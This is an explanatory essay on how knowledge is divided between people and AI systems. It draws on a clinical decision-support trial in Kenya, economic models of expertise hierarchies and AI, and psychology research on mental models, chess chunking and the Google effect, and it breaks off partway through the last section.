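# What people need to know when AI systems hold much of what is known

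## What does it mean to divide knowledge between people and machines?

The division of knowledge is the arrangement by which different people, and the tools they use, each hold part of what a task requires. Pilots, surgeons and shopkeepers have never worked from memory alone. They depend on colleagues, books, instruments and records, and economists, psychologists and cognitive scientists have studied how such arrangements work since at least the 1940s. Artificial intelligence (AI) has made the subject more pressing, because AI systems can now supply most recorded facts and do much of the mental work that used to require a trained person. People therefore have to choose what to go on learning and what to leave to a machine. (To say that a machine "knows" something means only that it can supply a fact or apply a method when someone needs it, whatever else may or may not go on inside it.)

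Vyonne Njeri is a clinical officer in Nairobi, Kenya, qualified to see patients on her own after three years of study and a supervised year. According to Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026), she examined a four-month-old boy with a fever and a stuffy nose and thought he had a cold. Then a yellow box appeared on her computer with a prompt to check his heart, because his heart rate was high. She listened with a stethoscope, heard a whoosh, and referred him to a specialist, who confirmed that he had been born with a heart defect. Njeri said that on any other day she would have missed it and the child would have gone home.

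The yellow box came from AI Consult, a program that the clinic network Penda Health runs on OpenAI's GPT-4o. GPT-4o is a large language model, a system that learns from huge amounts of text to produce text. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes how the program works. Each time an officer finishes a key part of the electronic record and moves on, the program sends the model the notes so far, along with a summary of clinical guidelines, some facts about Penda's practice, and sample cases showing which problems deserve which warning. The model returns a colour, a reason and a suggested action, but the officer makes the decision. Green means no concern. Yellow is advice that the officer can open or ignore, while red blocks the screen until the officer has read and acknowledged it.

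Njeri could look at the boy and touch him. Only she could put a stethoscope to his chest, and she knew what an abnormal heart sounds like. The model had much broader medical knowledge and ran its check on every visit, however busy the clinic was, but its only information about the boy came from her notes. If nobody had recorded his heart rate, the model could only have flagged the missing number.

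Njeri and the model have less information about each other. Njeri finds the tool's advice helpful about half the time and seldom wrong, which is a rough but useful record to remember. The model receives a description of the clinics, but this doesn't show which mistakes Njeri herself tends to make.

This mutual knowledge matters a good deal. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial of AI Consult with 103 clinical officers and 9,691 patients. An expert panel reviewed 1,000 of the red alerts and rated about 92% of the advice as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate. The officers followed it fully in about 20% of those visits, partly in 57% and not at all in 23%, and the panel judged 72% of these choices clinically unjustified. So the machine often gave the officer the right answer, and the officer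 did not use it. Officers with AI still recorded better diagnoses and treatment plans than those without it. Treatment failed for about 2% of patients in both groups, but the trial was too small to detect a modest difference in such a rare outcome.

### Kinds of knowledge

A *stored fact* is something a person can recall or look up without knowing why it's true, such as the normal heart rate of an infant. A *mental model* is a person's internal picture of how the parts of something affect one another, which they can use to draw new conclusions. For example, someone who understands how a hole between the chambers of the heart sends extra blood to the lungs can work out why a baby with such a hole might breathe fast, without being taught it. *Tacit knowledge* is know-how that a person gains through practice and cannot fully put into words. A textbook can describe a heart murmur as a whoosh,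 but a student has to listen to many hearts before she can recognize a murmur in a crying child.

Any of these kinds of knowledge can be either general or context-specific. *General knowledge* is useful to many people in many cases, such as how a disease works or what the guidelines recommend. *Context-specific knowledge* concerns one case or person, such as this boy's heart rate on the day of his visit.

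*Cognitive offloading* means using something outside the head, such as a note, a calculator or an AI, to do mental work. *Deskilling* is the decline of a skill through lack of practice. *Never-skilling* is the failure to acquire a skill because a machine did the work from the start. An experienced officer who began listening to hearts only when the AI prompted her would risk deskilling, and a student who trained with the AI from the first day would risk never-skilling. Agweyu and colleagues describe loss of skill as an open worry about AI Consult. There is also a hint that skills may improve, since Korom and colleagues found that the share of visits in which the officer's first entries drew a red alert fell from 45% to 35% over their study. The officers may have become better clinicians, or they may only have learned what to type to avoid an alert.

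*Verification* means judging whether work is correct and fit for its purpose. *Oversight* is broader and means watching an AI system, checking it and, where needed, correcting or stopping it. *Calibration* is how closely someone's trust in a source matches how often the source is right. The panel's verdict on the red alerts suggests that many officers trusted the advice too little, although haste, or a patient who could not afford a test, might produce the same pattern.

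### Three older accounts of divided knowledge

The economist Friedrich Hayek (1945), in *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, asked whether a central authority could plan an economy as well as many separate people could. He granted that a body of well-chosen experts might have the best scientific knowledge. But economic decisions also depend on what he called "the particular circumstances of time and place": a machine standing idle, a surplus stock, a ship about to sail half empty. This knowledge is scattered among many people and changes daily. They cannot simply send it to a central planner, who would need it as statistics, because statistics lump together things whose differences may be crucial to the decision. Hayek concluded that the decision should rest with the "man on the spot".

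That person still needs some information from the wider world, though surprisingly little. If tin becomes scarce, the people who use it need to know that they should use less, and they can learn this from its price. They do not need to know whether a mine has closed or somebody has found a new use for the metal.

The clinic fits this picture, with the model as the body of experts and Njeri as the person on the spot. The coloured alert also resembles a price, because it compresses a great deal of medicine into a signal that a busy person can act on. But language models weaken one step of Hayek's argument. They take in ordinary prose, so local detail that a statistical table would have left out can now reach the centre, and one model can go through Penda's thousand or so daily visits case by case. The model still cannot use what nobody notices or writes down. The person on the spot therefore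 keeps an advantage, though a narrower one than in 1945, and the size of that advantage depends on how much of the situation is recorded.

Unlike Hayek's buyers and sellers, who never have to meet, the people who interested the psychologist Daniel Wegner know each other well. In 1985 he and two colleagues described how couples develop a *transactive memory*, in which each partner knows some things and knows who knows the rest. One partner remembers the birthdays and the other remembers when the car needs a service, and neither bothers to learn the other's half. Researchers later extended the idea to teams at work. Wegner compared such groups to networks of computers and argued that they have to keep an up-to-date directory of who knows what, assign new information to the right member, and plan how to find it again. When the psychologist Andrea Hollingshead rewarded pairs for the number of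 different words they could recall between them, couples did better than strangers because each partner skipped the words in the other's area of expertise.

A knowledgeable partner is little help without a good directory. *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2024) cites an earlier experiment with GPT-4, a model OpenAI released in 2023. On a set of difficult diagnostic cases, GPT-4 working alone had a median score of 92%. Physicians with ordinary reference sources scored 74%, and physicians who could consult GPT-4 scored 76%. This is only one experiment with an old model, but such a small gain is hard to explain unless the doctors misjudged when to ask, how to ask or when to believe the answer.

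In the first version of Penda's AI Consult, officers had to press a button to get advice, and they used it in only about 60% of visits. An officer who thinks a baby has a cold has no reason to ask about the baby's heart. The later version runs without a request, so officers no longer have to know when to ask, but they begin to ignore a tool that interrupts them too often.

People can build a directory of who knows what by working together or from a description. The psychologists Moreland and Myaskovsky found that groups performed better after receiving an account of each member's skills. Most clinicians are learning about AI on the job. *Patients More Comfortable Than Doctors With AI-Driven Healthcare Decisions, Survey Finds* (Thompson, 2026) reports that 89% of 1,007 surveyed clinicians had used AI for work in the past year and that 20% had received formal training in it. What they learn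 goes out of date faster than what they know about a colleague or a spouse, since each new version of a model has different strengths.

Edwin Hutchins, a cognitive anthropologist, went further in the 1990s and treated people and their instruments together as one thinking system, an approach called *distributed cognition*. *How a Cockpit Remembers Its Speeds* applies it to airliners. As a jet slows down to land, the pilots must extend movable surfaces on the wings, called slats and flaps, or the wings will stop holding the plane up. The right speeds for doing this depend on the plane's weight. In the MD-80, a mid-sized jet, a pilot reads the weight off a display, finds the card for that weight in a booklet, and posts it where both pilots can see it. The pilots then slide small markers, called speed bugs, around the rims of their two airspeed dials to match the card. For a plane of 122,000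 pounds, one bug goes at 227 knots, the slowest safe speed before the slats come out, and another at 128 knots, the landing speed with the flaps at 40 degrees. After that, the pilots can watch the needle approach a mark instead of having to remember a number.

Hutchins argues that the cockpit as a whole remembers the speeds, and that it has abilities nobody could discover by studying either pilot alone. On this view, a division of knowledge should be judged by whether the whole system holds the knowledge reliably, so a pilot who cannot recite the speeds is no danger if the cockpit reliably holds them. The speeds are on the card and on two dials, and perhaps both pilots remember them too. The pilots check these against one another before landing. The card also shows the weight it applies to, so anyone can compare it with the weight display and notice if it is the wrong card.

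The clinic has less of this protection. Njeri and the model both work from the record she types, so if she enters a normal heart rate by mistake, the model has no other reading to check it against.

### What is new about AI

People have worried about storing knowledge outside the head since ancient times. In Plato's *Phaedrus*, Socrates tells of an Egyptian king who complains that writing will make people forgetful and give them only the appearance of wisdom. But people who consult a book or a search engine must still work out what the information implies for the case at hand, even if search engine users come to remember where to find a fact instead of the fact itself.

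Penda's clinics went through the change in a few years. In 2019 and 2020 the company added decision trees to its electronic records to remind officers of the guidelines for some common conditions. The trees, together with other efforts to improve care, raised adherence to guidelines from a national baseline of 40% to over 90% within a year. But they covered only what their designers had foreseen, and Korom and colleagues report that large gaps remained in how officers took histories and made diagnoses. AI Consult works on whatever the officer has typed and produces advice for that patient. It applies general knowledge to a particular case, which a person used to have to do.

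In a Boston emergency department, a patient with a blood clot in the lungs improved and then got worse, and the doctors suspected that the medication was failing. Researchers later gave the records to an OpenAI model. According to Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026), the model correctly linked the decline to the patient's history of lupus, a disease that can inflame the heart. Some systems also act on their conclusions. Fortune (2026) reports that an AI system in Utah prescribes medicine to patients with no physician involved, which physicians have warned could put patients at risk.

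As of late 2026, AI systems can answer expert questions in most fields with a written record, and they carry out many of the tasks that follow from those questions. The medical reference service epocrates reports that in the Boston study, a 2024 model found the correct diagnosis, or one very near it, in 67.1% of 76 emergency cases on arrival, compared with 50.0% to 55.3% for physicians. A newer Microsoft system, MAI-DxO, was more accurate than generalist physicians in simulated cases and chose tests with a lower estimated cost, according to International Business Times UK's *Microsoft Claims Its New Medical AI Diagnostic Orchestrator Is Better at Diagnosing* (2026). The Boston model worked from text alone, whereas a doctor at the bedside can also use images, sounds and the patient's manner.

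### Efficiency, safety and value

If a machine can do all this, what should Njeri still know? The answer depends on what the knowledge is for.

The question is partly about efficiency. Training a clinical officer takes four years, whereas the model in the Kenyan trial cost about four cents per patient. Economists who study how organisations divide problems between workers and experts have tools for deciding which knowledge is worth teaching to a person.

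Safety can require people to know more than efficiency does. They need to know enough to catch the machine's mistakes and to carry on when it fails. It may be efficient for Njeri to forget a table of doses that she can always look up, but forgetting how to listen to a heart would be dangerous. Even if she needs the skill only a few times a year, without it she could not do what the yellow box suggests.

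Some knowledge may be worth having for its own sake. A person may want to understand how the heart works, and a society may want citizens who understand such things, even if this never helps a patient. Trials that count diagnostic errors cannot measure the value of this understanding.

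## How does economics decide who should know what?

In economics, a piece of knowledge is worth learning if the learner will use it often enough to justify the time it takes to learn. Otherwise it is better to ask someone who already knows, though asking takes up that person's time. In *Hierarchies and the organization of knowledge in production*, Garicano (2000) weighed learning time against experts' time to work out who should learn what.

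### Learning or asking

Suppose a clinical officer sees 5,000 patients a year and needs ten hours to learn how to manage any one condition. When she meets a condition she hasn't learned, she phones a specialist, who spends ten minutes on the call. A condition seen in one visit out of 20 would lead to 250 calls a year, or about 42 hours of the specialist's time, so learning it pays off within three months. A condition seen in one visit out of 1,000 would lead to only five calls a year, so learning it would take 12 years to pay off. But a specialist who takes calls from 100 such officers meets the rare condition 500 times a year, so she should learn it.

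Garicano showed that this reasoning leads to a hierarchy. Many people learn to solve the most common or easiest problems, and a few specialists learn to solve the rare or hard ones. Each problem goes first to an ordinary worker, who passes it up only if she can't solve it. The worker has to try first because nobody can tell how hard a problem is until someone has worked on it. If people could tell in advance, they could send each problem straight to the right person.

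How many workers can one expert support? Ide and Talamàs (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy*, give a simple version of the answer. Let *z* be the share of problems that a worker can solve alone. Each worker takes on one problem a day, so she brings the expert a question on a share 1 − *z* of days. Let *h* be the part of a day that the expert spends on each question, whether or not she turns out to know the answer. Then *n* workers use up *h* × *n* × (1 − *z*) of the expert's day, and she is fully busy when this equals 1. Therefore

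*n* = 1 / (*h*(1 − *z*))

If *h* is 0.5 and *z* is 0.6, each worker brings a question on 40% of days, and each question takes half a day of the expert's time. A worker then uses a fifth of her time, so one expert can serve five workers. If the expert can solve 90% of problems, the five workers solve 5 × 0.9 = 4.5 problems a day with her help. Working apart, all six would solve 5 × 0.6 + 0.9 = 3.9. If a question took more than about 83% of a day, the expert would do better to work on her own problems.

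The expert is also better than the workers at routine problems, but she should leave those to them. She would solve 0.9 problems a day on her own, while her help lets the workers solve 1.5 more. A worker who stopped solving problems to advise the others would add nothing to their output, because they all know the same things. Economists call this *comparative advantage*. People should do what they are relatively best at, even when someone else is better at everything. Ide and Talamàs quote Alfred Sloan, a former head of General Motors, who wrote in 1924 that he worked "fairly hard, but on exceptions."

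Working in a team also changes how much each person gains from learning. If the expert learns to solve one more problem in every hundred, the team solves 0.05 more problems a day, which is five times what she would gain alone. When a worker learns more, much of the new knowledge covers problems the expert would have solved anyway, so it mainly frees the expert's time. In *Organization and inequality in a knowledge economy*, Garicano and Rossi-Hansberg (2006) modeled people who choose how much to learn and found that such hierarchies widen the differences between them. The least skilled learn relatively less than they would if everyone worked alone, and the most skilled learn more. Garicano and Rossi-Hansberg noted in a 2005 version of the paper that consultants and referrals can produce the same pattern, so it doesn't require a firm with a boss.

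If the officer can ask an AI, and asking takes ten seconds, then even the common condition's 250 questions take only 42 minutes a year. Learning the answers would take more than 14 years to save the ten hours spent on it. Counting only the time spent asking, almost nothing is worth learning. This calculation assumes that the officer notices that she has a question, gives the AI the facts it needs and gets an answer she can use. Officers at Penda's clinics often failed to notice that they had a question.

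### When the machine joins the hierarchy

An AI can also take over the work itself, and then what people should know depends on what everyone else is doing. Ide and Talamàs study this by adding AI to Garicano's hierarchy. In their theory, each person has a fixed level of knowledge between 0 and 1, the share of problems they can solve. AI turns computing power into any number of identical agents with a fixed level of knowledge. An *autonomous* AI can work on problems by itself and give advice, while an *advice-only* AI can only answer questions. The AI is *basic* if it knows about as much as the people who would be workers in a world without AI, and *advanced* if it knows as much as those who would be experts.

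Ide and Talamàs plot an example in which knowledge is spread evenly across the population and each question takes half a day. Under their equations, without AI, everyone who can solve less than about 76% of problems becomes a worker, and the rest become experts. The table gives the resulting incomes, where 1 is the value of one solved problem a day. The basic AI can solve 42.5% of problems and the advanced AI 85%.

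| Share of problems the person can solve | No AI | Basic autonomous AI | Advanced autonomous AI | Advanced advice-only AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.36 | 0.27 | 0.43 | 0.85 |
| 42.5% | 0.58 | 0.43 | 0.61 | 0.85 |
| 85% | 1.00 | 1.48 | 0.85 | 0.91 |
| 100% | 1.58 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 1.24 |

Basic autonomous AI amounts to a large supply of cheap workers. It lowers the pay of humans who do routine work, and the best experts switch to the problems that AI agents cannot solve. This leaves a shortage of experts for everyone else, so some people move from routine work to hard problems. In the example, anyone who can solve more than about 53% of problems now becomes an expert. The people who remain workers are worse off because the experts who help them know less. Someone who knows nothing used to get help from an expert who could solve 76% of problems, and now gets it from one who can solve 53%.

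A few professions show signs of this. Ide and Talamàs cite a study of investment banks in which junior analysts lost contact with senior partners as AI took over tasks the juniors used to do. They also cite a 2022 survey in which lawyers who handle mergers reported that AI had taken over document review, leaving junior lawyers more time for clients and legal analysis. Ide and Talamàs acknowledge that these are anecdotes.

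When autonomous AI is advanced, good advice becomes cheap and there is less need for middling human experts, so people who can solve between 76% and 85% of problems go back to routine work. The least knowledgeable gain because they can consult the AI, and the most knowledgeable gain because each can handle the hard cases of about 13 AI agents, up from eight or nine human workers. A person who knows exactly as much as the AI always loses, because any firm can rent the AI instead.

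Ide and Talamàs find that AI that can only give advice is best for people who know the least. It can't compete with them for work, and its advice is free because there is more AI than anyone can use. It is worse for top experts, who must compete with that free advice and have no AI workers to supervise. Total output is also lower than with autonomous AI, so a government that restricts AI to giving advice would make incomes more equal but reduce output.

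The pay in the last column of the table also affects people's reasons to learn. Everyone who can solve less than about 73% of problems earns the same 0.85, because anyone can get the same free advice. A person could study for years, go from solving none of the problems to solving 70%, and earn no more. When the AI is autonomous, its time has a price because it could be solving problems by itself, so a worker who needs less of its advice earns more. Ide and Talamàs hold human knowledge fixed, so they don't work out how this difference would affect how much people study.

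### Do the predictions hold?

Early experiments with AI assistants resemble the advice-only case. *Discussion of AI in the Knowledge Economy* (Garicano, 2025) lists several in which the least experienced people gained most. In a 2023 experiment with GPT-4, consultants who performed below the median improved by 43%. An AI that shortened taxi drivers' search for passengers helped only the less skilled drivers and narrowed the skill gap by 14%. The paper also lists payroll studies in which entry-level jobs declined in the occupations most exposed to AI while older workers gained, roughly as the theory implies for basic autonomous AI.

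The evidence from 2026 is mixed. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, who ran one of those payroll studies, reported in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...* (August 2026) that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed jobs was 19% below that of their peers. But according to Head Topics's *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* (2026), Statistics Canada found that youth hiring had also fallen in jobs with little exposure to AI. Fewer junior jobs would not be enough to confirm the theory, because it also implies that the remaining juniors get help from weaker experts, and these employment studies don't measure that.

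AI advice doesn't always reduce differences in how well people perform. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) describes an experiment with a nearly representative sample of working-age people in the United Kingdom. ChatGPT made them faster and better at every task, but it did not narrow the gaps between educational or occupational groups, and the gap between younger and older workers grew.

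*Verified, not generated* (2026) offers an explanation for such conflicting results. AI helped weaker users most when it supplied expertise they lacked or when its output was reliably good. Its effects were worse when users had to decide what to accept. For example, on a task beyond the AI's ability, consultants who used it were less likely to reach the right answer than those who worked without it. This could not happen in the theory, where a worker always knows when she has failed and advice is at worst useless. In practice, a wrong answer from either the AI or the worker may look right.

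The prediction that everyone keeps a job also depends on Ide and Talamàs's assumption that there are always more problems worth solving than humans and machines together can handle. An AI's time is then valuable, and comparative advantage leaves work even for people who know less than the AI. In an extension, they let computing power outgrow the supply of problems. Everyone who knows less than an autonomous AI then becomes unemployed, and the remaining experts handle only the problems the AI can't solve. If the AI can only advise, Garicano expects what he calls a "great compression", in which everyone works with an AI and wages converge.

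The economists Andrey and Seth, in *AI and its labor market effects in the knowledge economy*, object instead that some discussions of the theory call its expert a "manager", though this person only solves the problems that others could not. Real managers also set a direction, hire people and build a culture. Ide and Talamàs mostly consider only two layers, but firms can take more complicated forms, such as chains in which humans and AIs alternate.

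### Uneven abilities

The most doubtful assumption is that knowledge lies on a single scale, so that anyone who can solve a hard problem can also solve every easier one. If that were true, an AI that knew more than Njeri could handle all her cases. The AI at Penda does know far more medicine than she does, but it can't listen to a heart. Similarly, an AI may answer graduate-level questions and still misjudge what a particular customer wants.

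*The Turing Valley* (Ide and Talamàs, 2024, revised July 2026) replaces the single scale of knowledge with two kinds. Each problem requires both, and the AI is better than humans at one and worse at the other. The AI tries every problem first and passes its failures to a human, who needs a full day for each. Her wage then equals the probability that she solves a problem, given that the AI has failed to solve it. It therefore depends much more on how well her knowledge covers the AI's gaps than on how much she knows overall.

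Suppose that out of 100 problems, the human and the AI can both solve 20, only the human can solve 30, only the AI can solve 30, and neither can solve the remaining 20. If the human picked problems at random, she would solve half of them. If she worked only on the 50 that the AI failed to solve, she would solve 30, or 60%. The AI makes her time more productive because it solves 30 of the 50 problems that she would have failed on.

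Next, the AI improves at the kind of knowledge where it was weak. It learns to solve five of the problems that only the human could solve and ten that neither could. Now only 35 problems reach the human, and she solves 25 of them, or 71%. Her wage rises even though she gets fewer problems, because she spends less time on ones she can't solve. When knowledge is measured on a single scale, by contrast, the AI takes away only problems that a more knowledgeable human could also have solved.

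The result changes if the human and the AI can combine what they know on the same problem. Suppose that together they could already solve 12 of the 20 problems that neither could solve alone, including the ten that the AI has just learned to solve alone. Before the AI improved, 42 of the 50 problems that reached the human were solved, or 84%. Afterwards, 27 of 35 are solved, or 77%, so her wage falls. Njeri's patient with the heart defect was a case of this kind, because finding the defect took both the AI's prompt and Njeri's ear. An AI that could listen to hearts would therefore take away some of her most valuable work.

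This also makes it harder to measure what people contribute. Researchers often measure the gap between what a human and an AI achieve together and what the AI achieves alone. In the example where they can't combine their knowledge, that gap shrinks from 30 problems to 25 even though each day of human work becomes more valuable. Ide and Talamàs point to an experiment by Merali (2025) with more than 500 professionals and 13 AI models, in which stronger models did better alone but hardly improved what humans and AI achieved together. The shrinking gap alone doesn't show that the professionals' knowledge was losing its value.

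If the AI's weak points stayed the same, a person should learn to do whatever it does badly, as long as the problem comes up often enough to be worth the effort. But those weak points change, and neither version of the theory includes the time it takes to learn a skill. The AI may learn to do a task well during the four years a student spends learning it.

### Can the centre know enough to decide?

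Some of the knowledge people hold today is valuable because nobody else has access to it. Hayek thought decisions should stay with the person on the spot because local knowledge could not be gathered in one place. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig argue in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* (2025) that powerful AI weakens this argument in two ways. AI can turn local know-how into something a firm can copy and move, by learning from records, sensors and transcripts of skilled people at work. It can also process far more information than the people in a head office could.

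Some economists ask who should own the assets of a business, because owners have the final say when a contract doesn't cover the situation. In a chain of cafés, a manager who owns her café has a good reason to learn what the neighbourhood likes, because she keeps the benefit even if she falls out with head office. If she doesn't own it, her knowledge is worth little to her without head office's consent, so she puts less effort into learning. Head office can coordinate the cafés better when it owns them all. But if only the manager can hold the local knowledge, head office gains nothing from owning the café's ovens, and the manager should own them.

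Once AI makes the local knowledge transferable, the gains from coordination can make central ownership the better choice. Let λ be the factor by which joint direction raises the value of a manager's effort, and α the share of the value of that effort that she could achieve without head office. With two cafés, central ownership is sure to be better if λ is greater than 1 + 3α. If α is 0.2, that means joint direction makes effort more than 60% more valuable. With ten cafés, the threshold for λ is about 2.5 if head office can coordinate only five of them, and about 1.24 if AI lets it coordinate all ten.

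Most of Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's evidence comes from older technology. In the 1980s Mrs. Fields Cookies used a computer system at headquarters to decide when each shop should mix dough, bake and hand out samples. "The manager's responsibility is to execute the plan – not to plan," said Debbi Fields, the company's co-founder. Walmart used sales data to decide centrally what each store would stock. The four largest American retailers raised their share of sales from under 15% in the 1970s to over 40%. But larger firms don't necessarily leave less to local managers, and retail chains grew for many reasons besides computers. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig leave to future research whether firms that adopt AI move decisions to the centre. In a later abstract of *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, they write only that AI "can shift" control.

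They also expect some decisions to stay local. People still have an advantage when a decision depends on touch or reading a face, or when a situation is rare and there is little data about it. The law may require a human to decide, or people may want one to, as when a judge passes sentence.

Goldfarb, in *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, replies that knowledge can also move outwards from the centre. In a café chain, much of the know-how that is hard to write down is in marketing and supply at headquarters, while the local routine is already in a manual. A café owner with a capable AI could forecast demand and manage stock without belonging to a chain. Goldfarb cites an experiment in which individuals with AI matched teams without it on an innovation task. His argument depends on AI being widely available, and by late 2024 about 40% of American adults under 65 were using generative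 AI.

Both flows occur at Penda, where the officer's notes go out and medical advice comes back. She keeps the final decision only because the company chose to let her overrule a red alert. If the company made the alerts binding, the decision would move to the centre, even with the same information exchanged. Officers would then have less reason to acquire knowledge the AI already holds. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig warn that the same could happen across the economy, with people investing less in their own skills as control moves away from them.

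## If a machine can supply any fact, which facts belong in the head?

People combine facts to work out things that nobody has told them, and psychologists have spent decades finding out what they need to know to do it. An officer who can ask an AI in ten seconds has almost no reason to learn anything if she counts only her own time, but that calculation values each fact separately and leaves out what she could work out by combining them.

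### How the parts connect

Kieras and Bovair (1983), in *The Role of a Mental Model in Learning to Operate a Device*, tested whether people operate a machine better when they understand how it works. Understanding ought to help, yet almost anyone can make an international phone call without knowing how the telephone network works. They invented a device that nobody could have seen before, a control panel with a switch, a selector knob, two push buttons and four lights. The task was to make one of the lights flash.

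Forty people learned ten procedures for the panel, two for normal operation and eight for when a part had failed. Half learned the steps by rote. The other half first studied a description and a diagram, which presented the panel as the controls of a weapon from the television series *Star Trek*. Power ran from the ship through a booster into two stores, and the knob selected which store would feed the weapon. This group had to pass a quiz on the description. Then both groups went through the same training in the procedures.

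The people with the mental model took an average of 194 seconds to learn a procedure, and the rote learners took 270. Over three tests, the last a week later, the model group carried out a correct procedure 80% of the time and the rote group 67%. Some procedures contained unnecessary steps. After a week, the model group skipped these 48% of the time when they could, compared with 16% for the rote group.

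Three of the ten procedures accounted for most of the time saved. When one of the stores first failed and learners had to use the other, the rote learners took two to three times as long to learn what to do. The groups were about equal on most of the remaining procedures. Studying the model took 19 minutes and saved only 13 minutes of training. At that rate, the training time saved would have matched the study time after 15 procedures, not counting the errors the model prevented.

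In a second experiment, ten new people had to work out the procedures for themselves while thinking aloud. The five who had studied the model and still had the diagram in front of them needed an average of 7.4 actions to make the light flash for the first time, and the shortest procedure took seven. Four of the five who had not studied the model averaged 26 actions to find a procedure that takes five. When parts began to fail, the model group tried about nine actions per fault in the first round and the others tried 23. By the third round the others had almost caught up, so trial and error worked, but it was slow and confusing. Some people in the group without the model suspected that the device worked on every other attempt, or that the experimenters were changing the rules.

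The *Star Trek* description contained several kinds of information, any of which might have helped. To separate them, Kieras (1984), in *A Simulation Model for Procedure Inference From a Mental Model*, divided 30 people into four groups. One group learned nothing about how the device worked. Another read about the weapon's made-up physics, such as how it stores energy in "energon rings", but nothing about the controls. A third learned only how the parts were connected and where each control was, with uninformative part names like "pulser". The last group learned the connections, the *Star Trek* story and what each part was for.

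People who knew nothing about the device needed 24.3 actions on average, and people who had read the physics needed 17.7, which was not a statistically significant improvement. Both groups that knew the connections needed 6.3, so the story and the purpose of the parts added nothing.

The groups without the connections had only five people each, too few to rule out a small benefit from the physics. General principles can still be useful. The successful groups all relied on the principle that power must flow along an unbroken path from the source to the weapon. Kieras wrote a computer program that needed both a list of connections and some general rules about the flow of power to work out the procedures. The made-up physics, by contrast, described the insides of the parts, which people could neither see nor control.

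In other studies a mental model made little difference. In 1983 Frank Halasz and Thomas Moran taught people to use a calculator on which the user types both numbers before the plus sign. Some also learned how the calculator stacks the numbers in its memory, which helped them with problems that required a new method but not with routine ones. Christine Borgman found much the same in 1986 with students learning to search a computerised library catalogue. In 1985 Nancy Morris and William Rouse had people run a simulated industrial plant, and those who had learned the relationships that governed the plant produced no more than those given minimal instructions. Written operating guidelines did help people control the plant more steadily.

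Kieras and Bovair would have expected most of this. They argued that a model is worth having only if a person needs to infer something and couldn't do so without it, and that a telephone user never needs to infer anything. A model can also mislead. When the weapon itself had failed, a light on the panel showed that the main store was working, so there was no point in trying the other store. Most people in both groups tried it anyway. After a week, 11% of the model group handled this fault correctly, compared with 21% of the rote learners.

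An AI that supplies the right steps for every ordinary situation removes much of the value of knowing how a device works. That knowledge is still valuable when the steps don't fit, for example because the fault is unfamiliar, the goal is new, or the user hasn't described the situation properly.

### Why a model needs facts

The useful model of the control panel was a short list of facts. The booster feeds both stores, the knob chooses between them, and each store has its own button. A person could read these from a diagram on the wall, as the volunteers in the second experiment did. This works well with a dozen connections, but medicine and law have many thousands, and nobody can keep more than a few unfamiliar items in mind at once. The psychologist Nelson Cowan put the limit at about four in a 2001 review. Each new fact a person looks up counts toward that limit, so a problem that involves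 ten unfamiliar facts is very hard to think about even if each takes only a second to look up.

Experts get around the limit by recognising patterns. William Chase and Herbert Simon showed this in 1973 with three chess players: a master, a strong amateur and a beginner. Each looked for five seconds at a position from the middle of a real game, then tried to rebuild it on an empty board. After one look, the master correctly placed around 16 of about 25 pieces, the amateur eight and the beginner four. When Chase and Simon scattered the pieces at random, the master did no better than the others.

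So the master's advantage came from seeing familiar groups of pieces, such as a king behind a row of pawns, and not from an unusually large memory. Each group took up only one place in his mind. Chase and Simon called such groups *chunks*, and Simon estimated that a master knows tens of thousands of them. The study had only three players, but many later experiments gave similar results. Simon and Fernand Gobet pooled 13 of these experiments in 1996 and found that stronger players keep a small advantage even on random boards, perhaps because a few familiar groups turn up by chance.

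A machine that could explain any chess pattern on request would not give a beginner a master's ability to spot patterns. The beginner would have to notice that a group of pieces belonged together before asking about it.

Reading depends on stored knowledge in a similar way. In 1988 Donna Recht and Lauren Leslie gave 64 American schoolchildren, aged about 12 to 14, a story about half an inning of a baseball game. They had divided the children into four equal groups by whether they read well or badly and whether they knew a lot or a little about baseball. After reading, each child acted out the story with figures on a model field, retold it, summarised it, and sorted its sentences by importance. The children who knew a lot about baseball did better on every measure. Among those who knew little, good readers recalled and summarised the story no better than poor readers.

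Writers leave out what they expect readers to know. A baseball fan who reads that a batter hit a ground ball with a runner on first base knows that the fielders may get both players out, so the next sentence makes sense. Someone without this knowledge has to hold each event in mind separately. They could look up every term, but understanding the definitions also takes some knowledge of baseball.

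In a 2019 study, Tenaha O'Reilly and colleagues tested 3,534 high-school students on ecology. Among students who scored below about 59% on a test of background knowledge, knowing a little more was only weakly related to understanding a text on the subject. Above that score, the relationship was strong. The study was correlational, and the threshold will differ from one text to another, but the results suggest that a few scattered facts on a subject may be of little use until a person has enough of them to connect.

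In the 1980s, the psychologists George Miller and Patricia Gildea saw what happens without that background when they asked children to look up unfamiliar words and use them in sentences. One child looked up "erode" as instructed, correctly read that it can mean "eat out," and wrote "Our family erodes a lot."

An AI is more helpful than a dictionary here because it can rewrite the baseball story for a beginner or explain why the sentence about the family is wrong. But someone has to ask, and the child had no reason to because the child thought the sentence was fine.

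### What people remember when a computer remembers for them

In 2011 Wegner and the psychologists Betsy Sparrow and Jenny Liu asked whether people form a transactive memory with computers, as couples do with each other. Volunteers typed 40 pieces of trivia into a computer, for instance that an ostrich's eye is bigger than its brain. Those who believed the computer would erase their entries later recalled about 30% of them, compared with about 20% for those who believed it would save them. Telling people to try to remember made no difference. The lower recall of information that people expect to be saved became known as the *Google effect*, though the experiment did not involve using Google.

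In another of the experiments, people recalled which folder held a statement 49% of the time but recalled only 23% of the statements themselves. Sparrow and her colleagues took this as early evidence that people remember where to find information rather than the information itself. They acknowledged that the comparison was uneven, because the question about the folder included a word from the statement as a hint, while people had to recall the statements without one.

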